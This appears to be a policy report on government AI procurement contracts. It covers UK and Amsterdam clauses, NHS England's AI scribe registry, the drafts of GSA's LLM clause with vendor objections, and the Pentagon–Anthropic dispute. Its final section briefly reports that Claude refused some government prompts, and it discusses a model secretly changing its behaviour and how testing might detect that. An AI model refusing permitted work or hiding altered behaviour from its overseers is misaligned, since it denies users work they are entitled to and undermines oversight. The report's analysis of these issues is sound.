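The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. The Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance* describes the standard's purpose as helping those bodies give clear information about their tools and why they use them. In 2024, the government made the standard mandatory for central departments' tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public.

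The department has the duty to publish, but the vendor often has the information. The welfare office can explain why it bought the fraud tool and what staff do with a flagged claim, but it probably cannot describe the model's design, training data or test results unless the vendor supplies them. The standard gives it no power to demand these details, so the office needs a contract term that requires the vendor to provide them.

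The Model Services Contract may already require vendors to help with records under the transparency standard. It obliges the vendor to help the department publish "Transparency Information" at no extra cost. The definition includes information published in line with government guidance "from time to time", which seems to cover such a record, although the clause does not mention the standard. A vendor could argue that helping to publish information is different from disclosing a trade secret it has never shared. An express duty to complete the record's technical fields, and to update them whenever the model changes, would avoid that argument.

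Amsterdam's clauses contain such a duty for procedural information, since the city can require the vendor to fill in a register entry. The two sets of texts otherwise differ mostly in how binding they are.

| Subject | UK text | Does it bind the vendor? | Amsterdam's clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Optional question on whether the product uses AI | No, though a false answer might support a claim for misrepresentation | Purpose, design choices, data categories and risks, on first request |
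| Data | No use beyond the contract without written permission | Yes, under the Model Services Contract | A similar ban |
| Testing | Advice to agree how to monitor the model | Only if the buyer adds a term | Vendor must keep the system accurate and monitor its risks |
| Audit | General audit rights over matters such as charges and data security; advice to consider audits of algorithms | The general rights do; an algorithm audit may need an added term | Yearly audit that can reach code and training data |
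| Explanation | Advice to favor explainable systems | Only if the buyer adds a term | Vendor must supply the reasons for an individual result |
| Public record | Free help with publication | Yes, and this arguably covers transparency records | City may publish, and may require a register entry |

### NHS England's registry of AI note-taking tools

Ambient voice technology records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a summary for the medical record. A mistake could put a wrong dose or an invented symptom in the record. By 2025, several vendors were selling these tools to hospitals and family doctors. In June 2025, NHS England, which leads the health service, warned NHS organisations that tools that did not meet its standards were widely used and put patients and their data at risk.

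NHS England then moved its conditions to a point before the contract, by creating a national list of vendors. It announced the plan on 29 October 2025 in NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a notice to the market. To join, a vendor must show three things:

- **Medical device status.** The product must be at least a class 1 device, the lowest-risk class. Manufacturers generally declare this status themselves and register the product with the regulator.
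- **A current assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria.** These are the NHS's baseline checks on clinical safety, data protection, security and compatibility with other systems. The vendor must supply all the certificates they call for.
- **Evidence of benefit in the relevant NHS setting.** This can take the form of case studies or reports.

Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, called the national ambient voice technologies registry a "tactical response". He said it supplements the NHS's existing standards with safety governance and performance monitoring criteria specific to AI and language models (Digital Health, *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*).

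NHS England's registry of self-certified suppliers of AI notetaking tools opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 vendors, and NHS England urged NHS organisations to use it in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). The registry listed 23 vendors by 28 April, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026), and 30 by July, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. NHS England also kept revising its guidance on these tools, with the third version dated 29 July, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS* by the law firm Bird & Bird.

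The conditions clearly affected what vendors submitted. Thirty companies assembled evidence on safety and data protection to get onto a list that buyers were expected to consult, and any that lacked a certificate had to obtain one first. It is much less clear whether the software changed. The published counts do not separate vendors that obtained a new certificate from those that already had one. They also do not show how many applicants failed or whether any vendor corrected its product to get onto the list. A vendor can make a class 1 declaration without changing its code, and a case study on time saved may not cover rare but dangerous errors.

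The other weak point is checking that vendors comply. HTN's *NHS England plans self-certified supplier registry for ambient voice technology solutions* quotes the plan for a platform where vendors "self-declare compliance". NHS England tells buyers that "all assurance and decision-making" remains with the local organisation. A listing is not a commitment by the vendor to any particular hospital, so each hospital still has to examine the evidence, test the tool and write the conditions into its own contract.

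Those hospitals are also under pressure to buy. According to NHS England's page on the technology, a national planning framework directs NHS organisations to deploy the tools "at pace". A hospital with a deadline is less willing to negotiate at length, though it can turn to another of the 30 listed vendors.

### The choice between guidance and standard clauses

The government argues for guidance on grounds of flexibility and competition. In the 2020 guidelines, it told departments to match oversight to each system's use and risk, to describe the problem instead of prescribing a solution, and not to "impose unnecessary burdens that would deter suppliers", including start-ups. The technology was also changing quickly, so detailed terms could soon be out of date. These concerns are reasonable; for example, a small company may be able to answer a question about its training data but not to pay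 for a yearly audit.

Sanchez-Graells considers the British documents too limited. In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells observes that the 2024 version of the policy note seems to focus mainly on false statements that language models might put into bids. That risk is small compared with that of a faulty benefits system. But Sanchez-Graells also doubts that buyers can regulate through contracts at all, so this criticism is a stronger argument for an independent regulator than for standard clauses.

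The better argument for standard clauses is the government's own reason for using template contracts. The Cabinet Office says the Model Services Contract is meant to reduce legal costs and negotiation time, and AI purchases also require legal work and negotiation. Each department currently has to turn general advice into enforceable wording, often while negotiating with a vendor that has more experience of AI contracts. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, warns in *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) that organisations too often buy AI without the right questions, expertise or mandate.

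Model AI clauses already exist, so drafting is not the obstacle. The Society for Computers and Law, a British professional body, published model terms in SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2023), with one version that favors the vendor of an off-the-shelf product and another that favors the customer for bespoke work. Australia's government issued model clauses on 17 March 2025, a month after the UK's policy note. According to AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), from the Australian government's legal service, the clauses cover both bespoke AI systems and vendors' use of AI to deliver other services, and buyers can adapt them to a particular contract.

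Optional clauses of this kind would address most of the government's objection, because a department could still leave out the audit article when it buys from a start-up. Departments would still need staff to carry out audits. But a department without AI lawyers would at least start negotiations with a written audit right, and the vendor would have to ask to remove it.

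## What vendors objected to and what buyers conceded

Vendors can ask a buyer to change a standard clause before they sign, and some of those requests become public. The fullest record is for the GSA clause on LLMs. In 2026 GSA published two drafts, took comments on both and issued a final text, so anyone can compare what companies requested with what they got. Dutch buyers publish bidders' questions with their own answers, but there seems to be no public count of the questions about algorithm clauses.

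### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA issued the first draft on 6 March 2026, in connection with an update to its Schedule contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It issued a revised draft on 17 June and the final clause on 28 September. The June draft drew more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The number of comments on the March draft is harder to establish because commenters emailed them to GSA, and outsiders have to rely on the letters that commenters published.

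The March text is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes most of the June changes.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's license | "Any lawful Government purpose", and no refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Only the purposes and scope of the contract | No further change reported |
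| American-made AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | Vendor must "maximize" use of LLMs from US companies free of foreign control | Foreign-control terms remain, with flow-down exceptions for some open models |
| Contractor's internal use | Covered if it helps perform the contract | Exempt if the LLM is "incidental" to the purchase | Exempt unless the contracting officer says otherwise |
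| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful and neutral | Vendor "must ensure" that the LLM follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" on factual accuracy; the ban on ideological judgments is gone |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Flow-down | Vendor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate terms for four types of supplier | Only subcontractors that handle government data |
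| Open models | No special treatment | Foreign open-source components allowed if incidental and safe | Exceptions for fully open models and open-source components, but not open-weight models |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Vendor pays, with no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer fills in, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

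Seven of these eight provisions ended up easier on vendors than they were in March, and the exception is the one on suspension. The trade association that filed the most detailed objections had asked for notice and a chance to fix problems found in government tests, but GSA instead let agencies suspend an LLM without stating a reason.

The June draft was stricter in some ways, however. It replaced a duty to try to make the system truthful and neutral with an absolute duty to do so. The law firm PilieroMazza judged that the June draft covered fewer contractors than the March draft but imposed far more detailed and enforceable obligations on them.

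GSA also changed terms it had first treated as fixed. Under the March draft, an agency and a vendor could agree to revise the license and data terms when placing an order, but not the American-only rule or the neutrality principles. GSA still relaxed the American-only rule in June and cut most of the neutrality language by September.

### The license and the American-only rule

GSA's most valuable concession was narrowing the license. Under the March draft, an agency that bought a chatbot to answer benefits questions could have used it for any other lawful task during the contract. The June draft limited the agency to the work in the contract and to the product's commercially available features.

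The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the federal government, objected in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that every modern model has built-in safeguards, such as those against giving instructions for building weapons. It argued that if those counted as discretionary policies, the government could not buy the safe models already on the market, and asked GSA to exempt legal, security and essential safety safeguards. GSA probably dropped the ban, since Crowell & Moring's account of the June draft does not mention it and the association did not raise it again in August.

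On American-made AI, the association argued that no contractor could guarantee that every part of a system, from the chips to the training data, was free of foreign elements. It also argued that foreign governments could cite the rule to justify keeping their own data requirements, which would hurt American exporters. It proposed replacing the rule with a test based on who controls the model and where the weights are hosted. The June draft adopted a similar test, based on whether a US-incorporated company under US jurisdiction develops, manages and operates the LLM.

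Both drafts kept another foreign-influence provision, which required vendors to disclose whether they had configured a model to comply with non-US rules. The June draft required 30 days' notice of any change made for that purpose. A developer that adapted its model to the EU's AI Act would have triggered the duty, and a reseller might never have learned of the change.

### Who answers for somebody else's model

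In August the same association, by then called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, filed 26 numbered objections to the June draft. At least eight of them rest on the fact that most contractors neither build nor run the model they use. The coalition's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that a contractor cannot, for example, give 30 days' notice of an update that it learns about from release notes, or hand over test methods that the developer keeps secret.

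The June draft let contractors show that they had supervised their suppliers either by passing the terms down or by obtaining a signed attestation that the supplier had met them. The Coalition replied that the major model companies sell on fixed terms and do not sign attestations for individual customers. It wanted GSA to accept existing evidence, such as published security certificates. As an alternative, it suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. GSA, the buyer with the most leverage, would then negotiate in place of a small reseller, which would address the problem in Tillipman's example of a small firm that builds on Claude.

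Nvidia and Palantir both objected to the June draft. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, told GSA that the clause would shut open models out of federal contracts, because the publisher of such a model may never receive any government data and could not meet the flow-down terms. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for how a third party's model behaves, Will reports. Microsoft was also concerned about third-party and open models.

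Nvidia and Palantir each wanted GSA to make someone else responsible. If GSA had fully accepted both arguments, nobody in the supply chain would have been answerable for the model. The final clause mostly follows the argument of Nvidia, whose external affairs chief had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA conceded less to Palantir, keeping the main vendor responsible for carrying out the clause but requiring only best efforts when it chooses and oversees subcontractors.

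Nvidia and the Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association, appear to have lost on open-weight models, because GSA gave these models no exception from the foreign-control terms. PSC (2026) had called the flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Nvidia had cited a July letter supporting the models, signed by more than 230 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

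The missing exception may matter mainly when another company hosts the model for the vendor, because a developer that never receives government data does not appear to count as a subcontractor.

### Data and the vendor's own material

Vendors also objected that the June draft gave the government ownership of all LLM outputs, even those derived from a vendor's existing documents and methods. If a consulting firm used a chatbot to summarize its own handbook, the government could claim to own the summary. The Coalition said this would transfer the firm's property without payment.

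The Coalition's objection to the feedback rules was weaker. It claimed that a vendor that found a defect through automated error reports could not use them to repair its commercial product, even if the repair contained no government data. But the draft restricted only feedback that included government data and confidential information, so a report containing just a time and an error code would normally have been usable.

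The outcome is known for several of the Coalition's more specific requests:

| June draft | What the Coalition wanted | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's protected material must predate the contract | Protect material it develops independently later | Protects both |
| Outputs belong to the government even if they derive from the vendor's material | Leave the vendor's material out | Leaves it out, along with other companies' proprietary data |
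| Report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours | Report only breaches that endanger government data | Report material violations |
| Give 30 days' notice of model changes | Give notice only of changes the vendor can discover | If the developer controls the change, pass on its notice within five business days |
| Keep staff from seeing government data in normal operation | Let project staff read outputs, and clarify the rules on safety reviews | Support, security and similar providers may see data as far as the work requires |
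| Exempt LLMs in "common commercial products" | Exempt LLM features in all commercial products | Expressly covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature |
| Clause overrides all conflicting vendor terms | Override only terms on the security of government data | Still overrides all conflicting terms |

GSA therefore gave ground on definitions and deadlines but kept control over which document prevails.

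One change to the data terms came from Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University. At GSA's July listening session, Tillipman proposed a three-part test for deciding whether a record needs protection. Will notes that the final definition of government usage context closely follows that test. Unlike most of the changes vendors requested, this one made the data protection clearer without reducing it.

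### Neutrality and truthfulness

Few commenters defended the neutrality terms. In spring, the Coalition asked GSA to delete them, or at least to base them on published standards. It argued that historians and scientists often disagree for good reasons, so there may be no single truthful answer for a model to give. It also objected that the government planned to test models with benchmarks the government could keep secret. A vendor could fail a test without knowing what it measured, and then have to pay to remove the system.

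By August the Coalition had also objected to the absolute duty to be truthful. All current LLMs make factual errors, so every vendor would have breached that duty from the first day. The Coalition asked for a duty to use commercially reasonable efforts instead, and GSA settled on reasonable efforts.

Civil liberties groups worried instead about political pressure on vendors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn sent GSA a joint letter that listed the neutrality principles among their main concerns. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final text leaves less opportunity for such pressure, but that an official could still use the remaining words to "force the hand of a vendor".

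Tillipman greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the change showed how technically and contractually unworkable they were. GSA could not remove the underlying requirement, which comes from the executive order.

### Requests that GSA refused

Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule, and that the clause conflicts with normal commercial practice and would therefore make GSA's contracts less valuable. GSA went ahead, although it began with a deviation from its own purchasing regulation.

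The choice of a deviation also disappointed the Coalition, which had asked in spring for formal rulemaking before the clause took effect. PSC had wanted a phased timetable and lighter duties for small businesses. The clause took effect three weeks after GSA announced it.

The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another trade group, saw many improvements in the final text but said several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

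### Capture or correction

When a buyer softens a clause, vendors may have talked it out of terms it needed, or they may have pointed out mistakes. The history of the GSA clause supports both readings, for different provisions. The useful test is whether any vendor could have performed the original duty at a reasonable cost.

No vendor could have guaranteed truthful answers. The March draft also required a record of each agent's decision points, which is more than current systems can deliver. The Coalition warned in spring that LLMs cannot document all of their internal reasoning, and GSA accepted in the final clause that a summary of logged steps is not a faithful explanation of that reasoning. In both cases, GSA replaced a duty that every vendor would have breached with one that an agency might be able to enforce. A clause that everyone breaches is dangerous because it gives officials a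 reason to punish whichever vendor they choose.

GSA did give up something of value on the license and the liability cap, by contrast. Vendors could have granted a broader license, and they could have priced in higher removal costs or insured against them. The Coalition had a fair argument about liability, because the cost of removing a system depends on how heavily the agency relies on it, which the vendor does not control. But a cap of 25% also leaves taxpayers to pay the rest when a vendor breaches the contract badly enough to lose it.

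Comparing the final clause with the March draft also exaggerates what vendors won. GSA had no standard AI clause before October 2026, so vendors still took on new duties on data use, notice and testing. An agency that expects objections may ask for more than it needs in a first draft and can then make concessions without losing much that it needs.

GSA's changes to the technical duties look mostly like corrections, while its changes to the license and liability terms look like bargaining losses. Vendor influence alone does not easily explain what GSA refused, or why it strengthened the power to suspend. It also does not explain why civil liberties groups, which sell nothing to the government, welcomed some of the same changes as the vendors.

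The comments are weaker evidence of what each term would cost. A company has reason to call an expensive duty impossible, and GSA cannot easily check a claim about another company's internal systems. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused a change. A GSA spokesperson quoted by Will said the agency was incorporating feedback, but many commenters made overlapping requests, and the White House had its own AI policy. In early August, White House officials said the government would review closed models for security risks but not, for now, open ones. That may have influenced the exceptions for open models as much as any letter did.

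### Bidders' questions in Dutch tenders

Dutch buyers answer bidders' questions in a document called a *nota van inlichtingen*. For tenders that used Amsterdam's clauses, these documents could show whether vendors tried to limit the yearly audit, withhold source code or reuse the city's data. They would be better evidence than the GSA comments in one respect, because bidders ask about a contract they may have to sign within weeks.

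There is no tally of how often Amsterdam accepted, refused or amended such requests. Later Dutch texts give only a few hints. The national GIBIT terms eased some duties for vendors, while Bergen op Zoom added new ones. Some of the GIBIT changes may reflect the supplier feedback that Dutch public bodies were collecting in 2021, but the texts do not record who asked for them.

If bidders asked few questions about the algorithm clauses, that would not prove they found them acceptable. Some vendors may have added the cost of compliance to their price. Others may have ignored the audit right because they expected the city never to use it. Asking a question can also reveal a weakness, since a vendor that asks whether it must explain individual results suggests to the city, and perhaps to its rivals, that its model may be unable to. However, a Dutch court can reject a complaint about tender terms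 if the bidder did not raise it in time, so a vendor with a serious objection would have had good reason to speak up.

A count of answers could also mislead. Suppose the welfare office refuses 20 bidders' requests to drop its audit right but agrees to one request to cap the vendor's liability at the contract price. The count would be 20 refusals and one concession, although the concession might matter more to both sides. The record would also end before delivery. It could show that the audit right survived the tender, but the office would have to conduct an audit to find out whether the fraud tool met the contract.

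## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses

Public buyers usually write AI clauses to restrict a system or to learn more about it. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a clause that would have removed restrictions. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

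### The existing terms and the Pentagon's replacement

The fullest public account of the contract terms is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides mostly did not dispute the facts it set out. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Those contractors agreed to a version of Anthropic's use policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

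At first, the Pentagon was willing to work with Anthropic despite the two bans. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. GSA's March draft contained a similar license for civilian agencies.

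The new wording would matter for uses that are legal but that Anthropic's policy prohibits. Suppose an analyst buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks Claude to combine them with public posts into profiles of a million US residents. If this is legal, the new clause would permit it, even though the old policy would prohibit it as mass surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* cites a 2022 report from the Director of National Intelligence showing that agencies were already collecting commercially available information.

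The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesperson, Sean Parnell, who said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two bans barely restricted what the Pentagon wanted to do. But The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said on a podcast that Anthropic did not want the department to "bulk collect public information on people" with its system. The article is hostile and the magazine partisan, but if the quotation is accurate, the two sides disagreed about a real activity as well as about who had the final say.

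Anthropic said it banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. It argued for the ban on surveillance on the grounds that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

The dates below come from Judge Lin's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which includes the court docket.

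| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces a supply-chain-risk label and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
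| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, and Anthropic receives it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the measures challenged in California |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation challenged there |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
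| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later he instead called the company a national security risk, though using the act would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

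Civilian agencies reacted within days. On 27 February, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi platform. State Department officials were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub[contractor]".

The Pentagon kept talking to Anthropic. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, by about mid-April.

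### Two rulings on the same events

Both courts could rule because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the D.C. Circuit case concerns a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The California case concerns a separate designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) excerpts. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic the 2025 agreement even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused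 the clause. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, because "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two bans had been in place for years without trouble, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond beforehand and did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

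Anthropic made its final refusal and its public criticism in the same statement, so the timing does not show which court is right. The memorandum supports both readings because it contains complaints about both the company's terms and its publicity. Lin's ruling is more persuasive on the breadth of the response, because a buyer that objects to a contract term does not need to stop its other suppliers from using the same company's chatbot for unrelated work.

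As of December 2026, the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law still stands and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's final order permanently blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, but the Pentagon can still choose another vendor (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Because the ban is blocked, civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic.

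The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's company, accepted the Pentagon's demands.

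OpenAI's terms permit "all lawful use" and rely on existing law to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, a critical analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that current laws on both subjects have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules itself. It adds that a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed at first to promise additional prohibitions but gave little evidence of any.

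The clause's effect therefore depends on which version of the law it refers to. OpenAI's head of national security said the company meant the law as it stood at signing. Suppose the Pentagon requires human approval before a weapon fires, then drops that rule in 2028. If the clause refers to the law at signing, the old rule arguably still limits the use of OpenAI's models. If it refers to the law at the time of use, that limit disappears without any change to the contract. A date in the clause would be stronger protection than a vendor's statement of what it intended, which the Pentagon could dispute.

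OpenAI also described a "safety layer" that it and the Pentagon had agreed on. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, since his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the work. A technical safeguard could in principle block a use that the contract permits, so the contract's wording does not fully determine what OpenAI's models will do for the military.

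Less is known about xAI's terms. Reports that it accepted the demand do not show how its contract treats surveillance or weapons. Hegseth's January memorandum applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so new agreements with xAI and Google should contain the "any lawful use" language. The memorandum does not rule out additional promises about particular uses. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with the Pentagon and, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

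### Contract wording, use policy and built-in safeguards

A vendor can limit a customer's use of a model with terms in the contract itself, a use policy the contract incorporates, or safeguards in the model and the systems around it. The Pentagon's clause would have affected these limits differently.

| Means of limiting use | What Anthropic had in place for the Pentagon | Effect of an "all lawful uses" clause |
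|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Platform contractors agreed to Anthropic's restrictions | Would replace the restrictions with a broad permission |
| Use policy | Banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Would remove both bans |
| Training | Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions | Would not change a model that has already learned to refuse |
| Monitoring | Software scored the risk of each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores | Would change little |

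The Pentagon's demand was mainly about wording, because Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If an analyst had broken the surveillance ban, the company would probably not have found out.

Vendors do supply government versions that behave differently. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop activity that Anthropic considers harmful, while the monitoring in Claude Gov, the government version, cannot intervene. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, discovered the difference in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to adapt the service to the agency's work, while other customers kept the standard product.

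The two courts described these safeguards differently. Stanciuc reports that the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority took this as support for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Judge Lin treated the incident at the health agency as a commercial-model problem that Anthropic had promptly fixed, and stressed that the two bans for the Pentagon existed only as written terms.

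The Pentagon said in a court filing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behavior in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the label by signing. If the Pentagon feared a hidden change, a clause letting it use Claude for any lawful purpose would not have addressed that fear.

Testing addresses the risk of hidden behavior better than excluding one vendor does. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real tasks. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and must train a new model to replace it. Tests can miss a rare or well-hidden behavior, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the risk is a reason to test every vendor's models.

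### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's use policy. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military needs to know in advance what a critical system will do, and that it cannot be sure of this if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

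One episode supports that concern. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A commander cannot sensibly depend on reaching the company by phone during an attack. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" also need interpretation, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether a particular operation falls under them.

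Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. It knows how its models fail, and it told the Pentagon that its proposals came from that knowledge, without questioning the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic accepted in its public statement of 26 February that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that if Claude does not meet the government's needs, the government can just not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

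These arguments are partly compatible, since the government can decide which lawful operations to carry out and a vendor can decide which of them to supply. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI, and Anthropic did not claim a right to stop it. The hard question is what else the government may do to a vendor that refuses. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The warning is plausible, since the majority treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as sufficient reason to exclude it.

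The democratic argument also has a weakness, because Congress had not passed a law requiring AI vendors to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth imposed the requirement through a memorandum about contracts, which another secretary could reverse just as quickly. Anthropic's bans were no more democratic, but they applied only to its own product, and the Pentagon had accepted them for two years.

### The limits of the Pentagon's leverage

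The contract's value alone gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average, about 0.5% of Anthropic's $19 billion annualized revenue in March 2026. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much larger. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

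Anthropic kept the last two bans despite this pressure and an expected loss of billions of dollars. It had given up most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, before Hegseth set a deadline. The Pentagon got its clause by turning to other vendors. For a buyer with several capable suppliers, replacing a vendor can work better than pressing it to change.

OpenAI and xAI accepted the clause, but this is weaker evidence of leverage than it looks, because they might have agreed without any threat. They may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but they may also have wanted the business or had no objection to the term. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of Trump's order, so most of its negotiations probably took place before anyone knew how far the government would go.

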